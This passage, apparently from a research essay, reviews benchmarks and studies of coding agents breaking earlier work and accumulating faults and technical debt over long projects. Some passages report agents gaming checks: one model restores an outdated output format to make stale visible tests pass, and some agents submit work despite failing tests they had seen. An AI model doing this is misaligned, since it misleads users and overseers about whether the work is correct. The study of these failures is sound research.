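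These data fit the idea that large systems become harder to change, but they don't measure *r*, because developers also handle modules when they add features. Also, 21 releases are few for fitting curves. Belady and Lehman say their statistical model describes the behaviour without explaining it. Brooks, drawing on their earlier work, goes further and writes that sooner or later, fixing "ceases to gain any ground". But Belady and Lehman expect deliberate work on the structure to slow or reverse the decline, so growth alone needn't push *r* to 1.

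### How agents repair bugs in several places

Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four coding agents on 404 bugs that human developers had fixed by editing two or more separate places in the code. Such bugs are a good test of whether an agent can keep distant parts of a program consistent. The agents attempted 372 Java bugs between September and November 2025, and 32 Python bugs in April and May 2026.

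| Agent and model | Bugs repaired | Average change in failing tests | Repairs that increased failing tests | Largest increase from one repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | −2.17 | 1.7% | 80 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.4% | −2.16 | 2.5% | 47 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | +2.10 | 11.3% | 488 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | +1.50 | 10.4% | 543 |

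On average, the two weaker agents left more tests failing than before. This doesn't show that their *r* was above 1, because a few repairs that broke many tests dominate the averages. Without the one repair that broke 543 tests, Qwen Code's average increase would fall from 1.5 to about 0.1, and 58% of its repairs left the number of failing tests unchanged. One fault in a widely used function can make hundreds of tests fail, so the number of failing tests is a poor measure of the number of faults.

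Claude Code left no failing tests in 92.8% of its repairs, so at most 7.2% can have left an old test broken. For *r* to reach 1, those repairs would have had to add about 14 faults each, unless the tests missed much of the damage. The tests may have missed it, because the agents could run the tests for the Java bugs while they worked and were told to get every test to pass. These were also single repairs to established projects, so they are weak evidence about agents that spend weeks changing their own code.

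Scattered bugs were somewhat harder to repair. Claude Code repaired all 65 bugs confined to one method or class and 13 of the 15 most scattered ones. Codex repaired 60 of the 65 and 11 of the 15. The repair rate didn't fall steadily between these extremes, and both agents repaired 92% of the 51 bugs that stretched across distant files or packages. Distance alone doesn't seem to have brought these agents close to the point where repairs add as many faults as they remove.

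Failed repairs also consumed 33% to 440% more input tokens than successful ones, depending on the agent. If the same is true of the changes that a gate rejects, the attempt counts in the gate table understate how much compute a stall uses.

### Where the model is too simple

The formulas treat each attempt as an independent draw, but some faults are much harder than others. Suppose a perfect gate guards a program with 100 faults. Half of the agent's attempts succeed on 90 of them, and none succeed on the other ten. The average success rate is 45%, so the formula predicts that about 222 attempts will clear all the faults, but the agent clears the 90 easier ones in about 180 attempts and then makes no further progress.

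The results of Nashid and colleagues show this kind of clustering. All four agents failed on the same 12 bugs. If their failures were independent, their individual failure rates would imply only one or two such bugs. Eight of the 12 came from a single Java project, which supplied about a tenth of all the bugs. Running more agents, or the same agent again, may therefore help less than the formula suggests.

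An agent can complete more series of requests at the same average success rate if its failures are clustered in some of the series. If it has a 95% chance of getting each request right in every series, it completes 36% of 20-request series without a failure. If it gets every request right in the easier half of the series and 90% right in the other half, its average is still 95%, but it completes 56% of them.

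Faults also differ in how much harm they do. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes that a few faults cause frequent failures while many rarely cause any, and cites a NASA study that found this pattern. If a repair removes a daily crash and adds two faults that appear once a year, the program has more faults, but most users would be better off. A project can pass *r* = 1 and still improve for a while, as long as the new faults do less harm than the old ones. New faults can also do more harm than the old ones, as with the repair that broke 543 tests.

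*r* changes during a project and differs between parts of the code. In Linux, 85.8% of the bugs on the chains Xiao and colleagues found were in drivers and three other areas closely tied to hardware, where developers can't test every device. An agent that starts with simple repairs may have a low *r* for months, then cross the threshold when only repairs to tangled code remain. Reorganising the code or adding tests can lower *r* again.

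### What to count in the compiler's history

Carlini's account of the compiler's stall gives no figure for *r*, but a researcher could also estimate it by rerunning the same tests on every version in the commit history. The researcher would first need to separate the commits that repaired faults from those that added features. One commit can do both. Herzig and Zeller, in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, found that up to 15% of bug fixes in five Java projects mixed several changes in one commit.

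The tests should include programs that the agents never used as tests. The researcher would have to find the cause of each test failure that a repair introduced, and count failures with the same cause as one fault. Dividing the number of new faults by the number of accepted repairs would give *r*.

Some apparent regressions would be old faults that a repair exposed. Belady and Lehman note that programmers sometimes have to repair one error before they can detect another. If a compiler produced the right output only because two faults cancelled each other out, repairing one would make a test fail without adding a new fault.

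The researcher should calculate *r* separately for each stage of the project. A rise towards 1 as the compiler grew would support the idea that repairs had stopped helping. If *r* stayed low while accepted repairs became rarer, a strict gate or a few very hard problems would be a better explanation. The researcher would need the agents' session logs, including every failed attempt, to tell those two explanations apart and to estimate *q* and *c*.

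## How often agents break earlier work, and why they do not notice

Carlini's account has no figures for breakage, but several research groups have since measured it in other projects. They ask an agent to make one large change or many changes in a row, then check whether the old behaviour still works.

### Two earlier benchmarks

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, December 2025) asked agents to turn one release of an established Python project into the next, working from the release notes. On average, the human developers had edited 21 files per release, and 874 tests checked the agents' result. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved only 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% of those in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench screened by human developers, where each task is a single problem report.

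These scores don't separate regressions from unfinished work. The tasks no agent solved combined about 15 separate sets of changes on average, while the easiest combined fewer than two. The benchmark also has only 48 tasks, 26 of them from a single project. Scores depended heavily on the harness. GLM-4.7 solved 39.6% of the tasks with one harness and 4.2% with the other.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, March 2026) counted regressions directly. Each of its 100 tasks covers part of a Python project's history, 233 days on average. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another changes the code to meet them. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, and only two, both Claude Opus models, got through more than half.

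Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. This is weak evidence of a general trend, because if each model were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, 12 or more would show a rise about a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents finish the easy work early and then resort to trial and error. They instructed the agent that wrote the code not to run any tests, so we can infer little from the regression counts about agents that test their own work.

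### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) lets agents run the program and its visible tests at any time. It has 280 series of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request covers a stretch of history in which the developers changed both the code and its tests. Language models wrote the request descriptions from the developers' new tests, without seeing the developers' solutions.

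The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation, with no record of the earlier requests. When it submits its work, a separate program runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones, along with the project's original tests. The agent doesn't learn the result, and the next request continues from the same code whether or not the last one succeeded.

Some later requests deliberately replace earlier behaviour, so the grader drops any old test that the developers' own code no longer passes at that point. The developers' changes pass all the remaining tests at every step.

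Cuadron and Gupta had ten models attempt every series eight times. They report chain completion, which depends only on the final code, and a stricter measure that requires every request to pass when the agent submits it and no earlier test to break along the way.

| Model | Chain completion | Series with no failure at any step | Series with a regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
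| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

On average, the agents completed 51% of the series, but just under 40% without a failure at any step. In the other completed series, an agent made a mistake and repaired it by the end.

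The Claude Opus models improved quickly. Between Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5.5 (September 2026), chain completion rose from 39% to 67%, and the share of series with a regression fell from 42% to 23%. The three OpenAI models improved less, and the small differences between them may be due to chance.

The harness doesn't seem to explain the failures. Cuadron and Gupta ran four of the models on 58 of the series with three other harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, and none raised chain completion for any model. On the first attempt, all ten models failed the same 44 series. If their failures were independent, fewer than one such series would be expected. Evidently, some requests are much harder than others or have faulty tests.

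### Two success rates for single requests

According to the paper's summary, agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time, but in its results the same agents complete only 66% to 84% of the requests in the series. The gap arises mainly because a request counts as complete only if the tests of earlier requests pass too, including any that the agent has already failed.

Suppose an agent misses request 5, never repairs it, and does everything else correctly. Requests 5 to 20 then all count as incomplete, so the agent scores 4 out of 20 even though it carried out 19 of the requests correctly.

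The ten models' first attempts contain 55,545 graded requests. Every test passed after 73.0% of them. Another 18.3% counted as incomplete only because an earlier failure remained, and new failures appeared in the other 8.6%. When nothing was broken beforehand, new failures appeared in 6.6% of requests, so about 93% succeeded. The paper doesn't include the calculation behind its 95% figure, but that figure is close to this rate and to the 93% to 96.5% that the models achieved when they started from the developers' own code.

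A failure rate of about 5% per request is enough to explain the strict results, because small risks add up over 20 requests. If each model's failure rate had stayed constant throughout a series, its share of series without a failure would have been within three percentage points of what Cuadron and Gupta measured.

Among series with no failure so far, the average chance of a first failure rose slightly, from 3.7% per request in the first five requests to about 5% in the next ten and 5.3% in the last five. This could mean that agents find a program harder to extend as it grows, but the later requests may also have been harder. Series still free of failures after 15 requests are probably the easier ones, so the true rise could be larger. Twenty requests are too few to show whether the rate would level off or keep climbing.

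### Whose work the agents break

Only about 2.5% of requests broke a test that had passed before, but of the 1,645 series in which a request failed, 44% first failed with such a regression. In 38.5%, all the tests for the new request passed and only earlier behaviour broke, so a grader that ran only the new tests would have accepted the work.

The agents mostly broke their own earlier work. When a series' first failure was a regression, the agent had broken a test from an earlier request in the same series 85% of the time. The most recent request whose work it broke was typically three requests back, and in over a third of these regressions the agent broke something from five or more requests back.

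Cuadron and Gupta trace one case in Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators, which are labels put above a function to give it extra behaviour. Two of them describe a command's inputs, and each also had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 did this correctly.

Request 9 asked for the three decorators to work together on one function, and its description didn't mention using one alone. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 looked for older behaviour it should keep. It found in the commit history that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded there was nothing to preserve. It rewrote two of them so that they no longer registered a command by themselves. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the series.

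GPT-5.6 checked the history, and the code available to it showed what each decorator did, but it wrongly treated recent behaviour as unimportant. Half of all the models' attempts that reached this request got it right.

The agents broke few tests compared with the number of new ones they passed. A series has 174 new tests on average, so the ten models' first attempts had about 490,000 new tests to pass. The agents failed about 5,900 of these and broke about 6,500 tests that had passed before, roughly one for every 75 new tests. Large requests with hundreds of tests dominate this count, and a single broken test can reflect a serious fault. Even so, these agents were far from breaking as much as they added.

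Results for web applications are similar. *EvoWeb* (2026) reran old tests after later requests and found that 5.2% of the tests that had passed no longer fully passed. Of the tests that had failed, 29% gave a better result, so the later work also repaired some old faults.

### Why the agents' own tests miss the damage

The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that passed these local tests still failed almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%).

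An agent that misunderstands a request tends to write a test with the same misunderstanding, and an agent that doesn't know about an old feature has no reason to test it. GPT-5.6 checked that its decorators worked together, as the request required, and ran the project's visible tests, which didn't cover request 8.

The visible tests can cause a regression. In lkml, a Python library that writes files in a data-modelling language, requests 2 and 3 had removed a colon from the output format. The developers had updated the matching tests, but BOBA-Bench kept the new versions hidden, so two visible tests still required the colon. Request 4 asked only for a way to write out lists. Claude Fable 5 noticed the two failing tests, correctly noted that they had failed before it started, and put the colon back to make the visible tests pass, which broke the work from requests 2 and 3. It restored the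 correct format three requests later.

Agents sometimes submit their work even after seeing a test fail. In a sample of 300 misses, at least 14% of the agents had seen one of the failing tests in their own test output, and their last mention of it still reported a failure.

Lost memory also seems to matter. In earlier runs, Cuadron and Gupta kept a single conversation going for a whole series and stopped at the first failure. Fable 5 completed 65.7% of the series this way, compared with 36.4% without a failure on its first attempts with fresh conversations. The single conversation also had higher rates for GPT-6 Astra (52% compared with 36%), Kimi K3 (48% compared with 33%) and GPT-5.6 (44% compared with 33%). The two sets of runs weren't designed as a comparison, so other differences may have contributed. But an agent should be less likely to break a feature if it has just built it and still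 has the request for it. A single conversation can hold twenty requests but not months of work.

Agents miss their mistakes in other programming languages too. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 73 tasks in four languages, where the agents had to extend features in several stages. In the stages after a failure, the agents missed the earlier error about 95% of the time, and their own tests rarely covered earlier stages.

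### Building on a mistake

An agent may do badly late in a series because it has written poor code, which is hard for anyone to extend, or because the code contains mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta designed two experiments to separate these explanations.

In one experiment, agents received the same request on two versions of a project. The developers had written the earlier features in one version, and the agent had written them in the other, retrying until every hidden test passed. Across eleven models, the success rate on the next request averaged one percentage point lower with the agent's code, and no model lost more than four points. The difference didn't grow steadily between the fifth request and the fifteenth. This comparison leaves out the code that agents never got right even with retries, which may well have been the worst code. But agent code that passed the tests seems to have been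 nearly as good to build on as the developers' code, at least over this short series of requests.

Mistakes did much more harm. In the other experiment, the researchers continued from a point where an agent had just submitted wrong work. They counted only failures of the next request's own tests, so the old mistake didn't count twice. Requests that follow a mistake also tend to be harder, so for comparison the researchers gave three of the models the same requests on the developers' code.

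| Failure rate on the next request | Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a correct request | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After a miss that nobody repaired | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| The same requests, on the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, harder requests account for roughly half of the increase. The rest appears to come from the broken code, although for Fable 5 that part could be due to chance. For Kimi K3, harder requests explain none of the increase.

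Each failed request seems to make later ones more likely to fail. In the main runs, the average success rate on the next request was about 93% when no earlier request had failed, 88% after one failure, 82% after two, and 74% after three or more. These averages exaggerate the effect, because series with many failures tend to be harder.

Agents seldom repair the damage on their own. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a series passed again, usually within one or two requests. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) likewise found that agents rarely repair test failures they inherit.

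This differs from the stall in Belady and Lehman's models, where a team spends more and more of its time on repairs. The agents in BOBA-Bench spent hardly any time on repairs because they had not detected the faults. They kept adding features while the old faults made new faults more likely.

### Asking another agent to check

A project could have a second agent review each change. To see whether this would catch what the first agent missed, Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong submissions from each of the ten models. They paired each with a correct submission for the same request by the same model, and asked all ten models to accept or reject every submission. The reviewers could write and run tests, and didn't know which model had written the code.

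None of the models was a reliable reviewer. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong submissions. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, rejecting 23% of the wrong submissions and 8% of the correct ones. It rejected the wrong submission and accepted the correct one in only 19% of the pairs.

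Several models also accepted their own wrong submissions more often than others'. The OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own and 37% to 52% of others', while Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of others'. Since the reviews were anonymous, the models may simply have missed these mistakes for the same reasons they made them.

The test was hard because the authors had already tested and submitted all of this code, so most of the mistakes they could easily spot were gone before the review started. A reviewing agent might therefore be more useful on unfinished work. But BOBA-Bench gives little reason to expect a second agent to catch what the first one misses when neither has the right tests.

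### One message and one repair

A user who tries a new feature can often tell that something is wrong without knowing why. Whenever any test for the requests so far failed, Cuadron and Gupta imitated such a user by telling the agent only that verification had failed. The agent then had one attempt at a repair, in a fresh conversation, before the next request.

Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained the most, going from 46% to 69%, while GPT-5.6 gained only one point. A restart without the message didn't help in an earlier version of the experiment, so the agents benefited from learning that they had failed.

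But the repairs also broke working code. The share of series with a regression rose for all ten models, by 3 to 9 percentage points, although for six of them the rise could be due to chance. An agent in a fresh conversation first has to work out what the earlier code was for, and it doesn't know which part is wrong. The repairs also took 47 to 294 extra model calls per series.

More specific information helped more than further attempts. In another experiment, the researchers started from every point in these runs where the message was sent, and compared a bare message with one that listed the failing tests.

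| One repair attempt | Misses repaired | Attempts that broke a passing test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5, bare message | 16.8% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5.5, failing tests named | 44.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, bare message | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, failing tests named | 37.1% | 12.6% |

Even after four attempts with the bare message, Opus 5.5 had repaired only 28.8% of the misses and GPT-6.1 Sol 14.4%.

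These figures give a rough idea of how close the agents are to adding one fault for every fault they remove, the point at which repairs stop helping. With the failing tests named, Opus 5.5 damaged something in 12.0 attempts for every 44.5 misses it repaired. If each damaging attempt added one fault, it would have added about 0.27 faults for each one it removed. GPT-6.1 Sol would have added 0.34, and with the bare message both would have added about 0.4. These ratios are well below 1 and similar to the middle of the range for human programmers. The true values may be higher, because one attempt can add several faults and the hidden tests don't reveal all of them.

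The agents' repairs removed more faults than they added, but most attempts removed none. In BOBA-Bench, faults accumulated mainly because agents didn't find them or couldn't repair them.

### How far the results carry over

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and most of its projects are small. The program typically has about 1,200 lines of code when a series begins, and the largest has about 34,000, a third of the size of Carlini's compiler. A program of 1,200 lines has few features that can interfere with one another, and an agent can read all of it before making a change. Regressions could well be more common in a large program, though large projects often have better tests.

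The requests are also less reliable than requests written by a person. The models that checked the descriptions had seen the hidden tests, and no human has reviewed the descriptions yet. In trials on the developers' code, two models failed about a fifth of the requests in all 16 attempts. A model that later reviewed the failures in the main runs attributed 17% of them to a test that was stricter than its description or contradicted it. Nearly all the requests with suspect tests were possible, since at least one model passed each of them in another attempt. But a test can be unfair and still passable, so the agents' real error rate is probably somewhat lower than the reported one.

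Memorised code could have inflated the scores. Given the start of a change from one of these projects, three of the Claude models reproduced the rest almost word for word in 14% to 19% of cases. They didn't complete measurably more series from the projects they had memorised, though the samples were too small to rule out an effect.

### What a merge gate would change

The most important difference between Carlini's compiler and BOBA-Bench is which tests the agents could see. Most projects add regression tests as they grow, but BOBA-Bench hid the tests for finished requests and instructed the agents not to modify test files. Each program grew by 20 requests while its visible tests stayed much the same or, as in lkml, went out of date.

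In an early version of the experiment with human and agent code, the agents could see the tests for finished requests. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 succeeded on about 93% to 94% of the next requests without these tests and on 4 to 5 percentage points more with them, so the visible tests prevented more than half of the failures. A model that succeeded on 98% of requests instead of 94% would complete 67% of 20-request series without a failure, instead of 29%. Part of the gain came from names and conventions in the tests that helped the agents guess what the next hidden tests required. But a growing test suite would probably still have prevented many of the failures in BOBA-Bench.

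The regressions that the benchmark counted made up 44% of first failures, and a merge gate that ran the tests for all earlier requests would have stopped all of them. In the other 56%, the agent failed only the tests for the new request. To stop those failures, the gate would also need a correct test for each new feature before the agent submitted the feature.

Running such a gate would be cheap. Cuadron and Gupta estimate that each check would cost about a tenth of a cent in computing, whereas calls to the five models they priced cost about $9 to $22 on average for a whole series. Writing the tests is the difficult part. When four models wrote test suites from the descriptions alone, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of them, so a gate made of such tests would reject a lot of good work.

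False alarms matter because agents act on them. In one experiment, the researchers sent the failure message after half of Opus 5.5's correct submissions as well as after its wrong ones. It completed 67% of the series, compared with 76% when all the messages were accurate and 69% with no messages. It had tried to repair working code, and 44% of the series had a regression, compared with 20% with no messages. A real gate would at least identify the failing test, so the agent could check whether the test itself was wrong.

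BOBA-Bench doesn't show how far agents would get with a good gate, because its agents never saw the code of the hidden tests they failed and most of the time didn't learn that they had failed. Carlini's agents had large test suites, a trusted compiler to compare with and, towards the end, a merge gate. Unnoticed regressions can explain why an unchecked project goes wrong, but they explain the stall in Carlini's project less convincingly, because the agents could see many of the failures and still couldn't get past them.

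## Whether agent-written code becomes harder to change

Even a merge gate that caught every regression wouldn't guarantee progress. A program can pass all its tests and still be so badly organized that the next change is difficult. The same calculation may appear in several places, or one function may have grown to hundreds of lines. Programmers call the extra work this creates for later changes "technical debt". As debt builds up, a larger share of an agent's changes may go wrong, so the agent would need more attempts to produce each change that the gate accepts.

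### How one change becomes five

Suppose the online shop needs the price with tax in five places: the checkout page, the confirmation email, the invoice, the refund form and the monthly sales report. The owner asked for these features one at a time, and the agent wrote the calculation again in each new session. All five versions are correct and pass their tests.

Then the government cuts the tax on toys from 20% to 10%. If the features shared one function, the agent would only have to change one number. Instead it has to find five calculations that may not look alike. The checkout page multiplies the price by 1.2, the refund form adds a fifth, and the sales report divides the amount customers paid by six to work out the tax. A search for "1.2" won't find the last two. If the agent overlooks the refund form, a customer can buy toys for 49.50 euros and return them for 54.

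The regression tests don't help here. The old test for the refund form checks for 20% tax, so it passes as long as the agent doesn't change the form. If the agent corrects the form, the test fails until somebody updates the test too.

If an agent has a 95% chance of finding each copy, it finds all of five copies 77% of the time and all of ten copies 60% of the time. With more copies, the agent succeeds less often on the same request, even though it is as capable as before.

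### What happens to the code as agents extend it

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured how the structure of agents' programs changes over time. They wrote 36 problems in which an agent builds a program from scratch and extends it over three to eight stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to handle Python, but later checkpoints add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. An agent that builds Python's rules into the whole program at the start will have to rewrite much of it later.

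The agent starts each checkpoint in a new session with only the new description and its own earlier code. It never sees the tests. The descriptions cover only what the program should do, so the agent makes all the design decisions.

The researchers track two properties of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a known pattern of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a weight of

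CC × √(lines of code),

where CC, the cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the function and rises with each branch. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions whose CC is above 10. For example, ten functions with 16 lines and a CC of 3 weigh 12 each. If the program also has one function with 100 lines and a CC of 20, that function weighs 200, and erosion is 200/320, or 62.5%.

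Erosion rose in 77% of the series and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complicated functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one series, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240. The model replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

The researchers also measured 473 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the GitHub projects. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the GitHub projects, but more slowly than in the agents' programs. The comparison is somewhat uneven because most of the GitHub projects are established, and a single change makes less difference to a large body of old code than to a new program.

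Newer models write less repetitive code. The table gives results from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, as of November 2026.

| Model and effort setting | Checkpoints passing all tests so far | Checkpoints passing their own tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
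| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

Erosion shows no such clear improvement, and it depends heavily on the model's effort setting. At the highest setting, Opus 5.5 wrote much less eroded code than at medium, but it solved slightly fewer checkpoints. Solve rates are low partly because the tests cover unusual cases that the agent has to infer from the description. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 passed the tests of the main, explicitly described behaviour at 74% of checkpoints.

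Agents get worse results as these programs grow. In the original experiments, the share of checkpoints that passed the main tests fell from 65% at the start of a series to 36% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. But later checkpoints may simply be harder, so this doesn't show that the poor structure caused the worse results.

### The same task on two versions of the code

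A fairer test gives an agent the same task twice, once on code that human developers prepared and once on code that the agent prepared itself. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* ran this test in October 2026. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 series of three tasks each, built from the histories of 50 Python projects. The study tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, each with the models GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

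On the second and third tasks, the agents passed the new tests 5.6 percentage points less often when they worked on their own earlier code. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the other direction, on the first task, where both versions were identical.

The next table uses a stricter standard, which requires the tests of all earlier tasks to pass as well.

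| Second and third tasks | Number of pairs | Success on developers' code | Success on agent's own code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's code already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's code passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The whole disadvantage comes from cases where the agent started with broken code. The 1.9% is low mainly because an old failure counts against the agent until somebody repairs it. But even on the new task alone, agents did 7.6 points worse when they started with broken code than when they started with the developers' code.

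Building on the agent's earlier work brought no measurable disadvantage when that work had passed its tests. This held after the researchers removed tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved. They also examined six properties of the earlier changes, such as size, complexity and how much other code depended on them. None clearly predicted failure on the next task, but with only 36 such failures, they could have missed a moderate effect. Cuadron and Gupta likewise found only a small average gap between verified agent code and human code.

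One case resembles the shop's copied tax calculation. An agent had to make unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes, accept text directly. Its code dropped the line endings when splitting the text into lines, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to make another part of the library accept text. The agent found its earlier solution and reused the faulty logic, so the library had the fault in two places. When the agent started the second task from the developers' code instead, it completed the task correctly.

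In another case, code that passed its tests caused failures later. The agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has some of Python 2's names. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the places its task required. Both solutions passed the tests for that task and the next one. On the third task, which had nothing to do with those names, 8 of 10 tests failed with the agent's version because code from later in the project's history relied on the developers' definitions. This may overstate the danger in a project written only by agents, since they would have no reason to rely on definitions the project never had.

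### Longer series on larger projects

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the histories of seven well-known open-source projects into 98 milestones, which are groups of changes that together achieve one goal. A milestone changes 27 files on average. An agent works through 9 to 23 milestones per project and can start each one once it has finished the milestones it depends on.

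The researchers score each milestone on two measures. Recall is the share of the new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares the number of tests the agent fixed with the number it broke:

precision = (fixed + 1)/(fixed + broken + 1).

The milestone's score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. The best score was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote Carlini's compiler. The leading models scored over 80% on isolated milestones that started from the developers' code. No model fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones in the continuous setting.

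These scores may exaggerate the damage. On average, a milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 50 old ones has a recall of 100% and a precision of 18/68, or 26%, which gives it a score of 42%. Yet it broke less than 1% of the old tests, possibly through a single fault.

Over a series, the agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, but precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues describe a snowball effect, in which errors accumulate faster than agents fix them. The benchmark doesn't show how much of this buildup came from poorly structured code, because the code also contained mistakes the agents hadn't fixed.

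The newest models in these experiments, such as Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out in February 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests did worst, and within each model family, the models that read more of the code tended to score higher.

### How the results fit together

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Orlanski and colleagues measured the code itself, whereas SWE-Maintain measured what agents achieved when working on it. Code can become messier for some time before the mess causes failures, especially if an agent can still read the whole program in each session.

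It also matters whether anybody checked the earlier work. In SWE-Milestone, agents built on their own earlier work, including its mistakes. The disadvantage in SWE-Maintain disappeared once the earlier work passed its tests. Unrepaired mistakes therefore probably caused some of the drop in SWE-Milestone, although larger projects may also suffer more from poor structure.

But the finding that verified agent code is as good as human code rests on narrow evidence. A typical project in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines, and the developers' solutions typically changed 17 lines. If the agents' changes were about as large, the agents had written only about 2% of the program by the third task. Human developers had already chosen the structure, so the experiment could hardly show whether agents choose a bad one. In SlopCodeBench, the agents design everything, and they tend to add new logic to functions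 that are already large. Similarly, in the ProgramBench benchmark, agents often put a whole program into one file.

All of these series are far shorter than the nearly 2,000 sessions behind Carlini's compiler. A small loss of quality per change might go unnoticed after three tasks but become serious after a thousand. The best evidence against such a decline is the 105,000-line compiler that GLM 5.2 wrote, which new agents extended without any record of the original work. But this is a single program with a conventional design and good tests, so it shows that large agent-written programs can remain workable, not that they usually do.

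The evidence that undetected mistakes hold agents back is much stronger than the evidence that poor structure does, but poor structure remains a plausible cause of stalls in long projects that agents design themselves.

### What maintainers accept

The people who maintain a project have to keep working with the code they accept, so their decisions reflect how hard they expect it to be to change. In a March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers of SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI models, most of which had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a human or a model had written each change.

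The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Poor code quality was only one of the reasons. Some of the changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, even though they passed every test. The models also had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR suspects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. It improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

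Newer models still score lower when grading includes design. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reported two sets of July scores for the same tasks. GPT-5.5 led on basic solutions, at 56.8%, but fell to 15.9% when grading also covered taste and design. Fable 5 took the lead on that stricter measure with 29.1%, down from 46.5%. A ranking based only on whether code works can therefore be a poor guide to which agent writes code that maintainers would want to keep.

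Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source maintainers write tasks and grading criteria for its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Each spent over 40 hours per task. Some criteria are blocking, which Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* defines to mean that a maintainer reviewing the code would not approve it if it failed them. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score.

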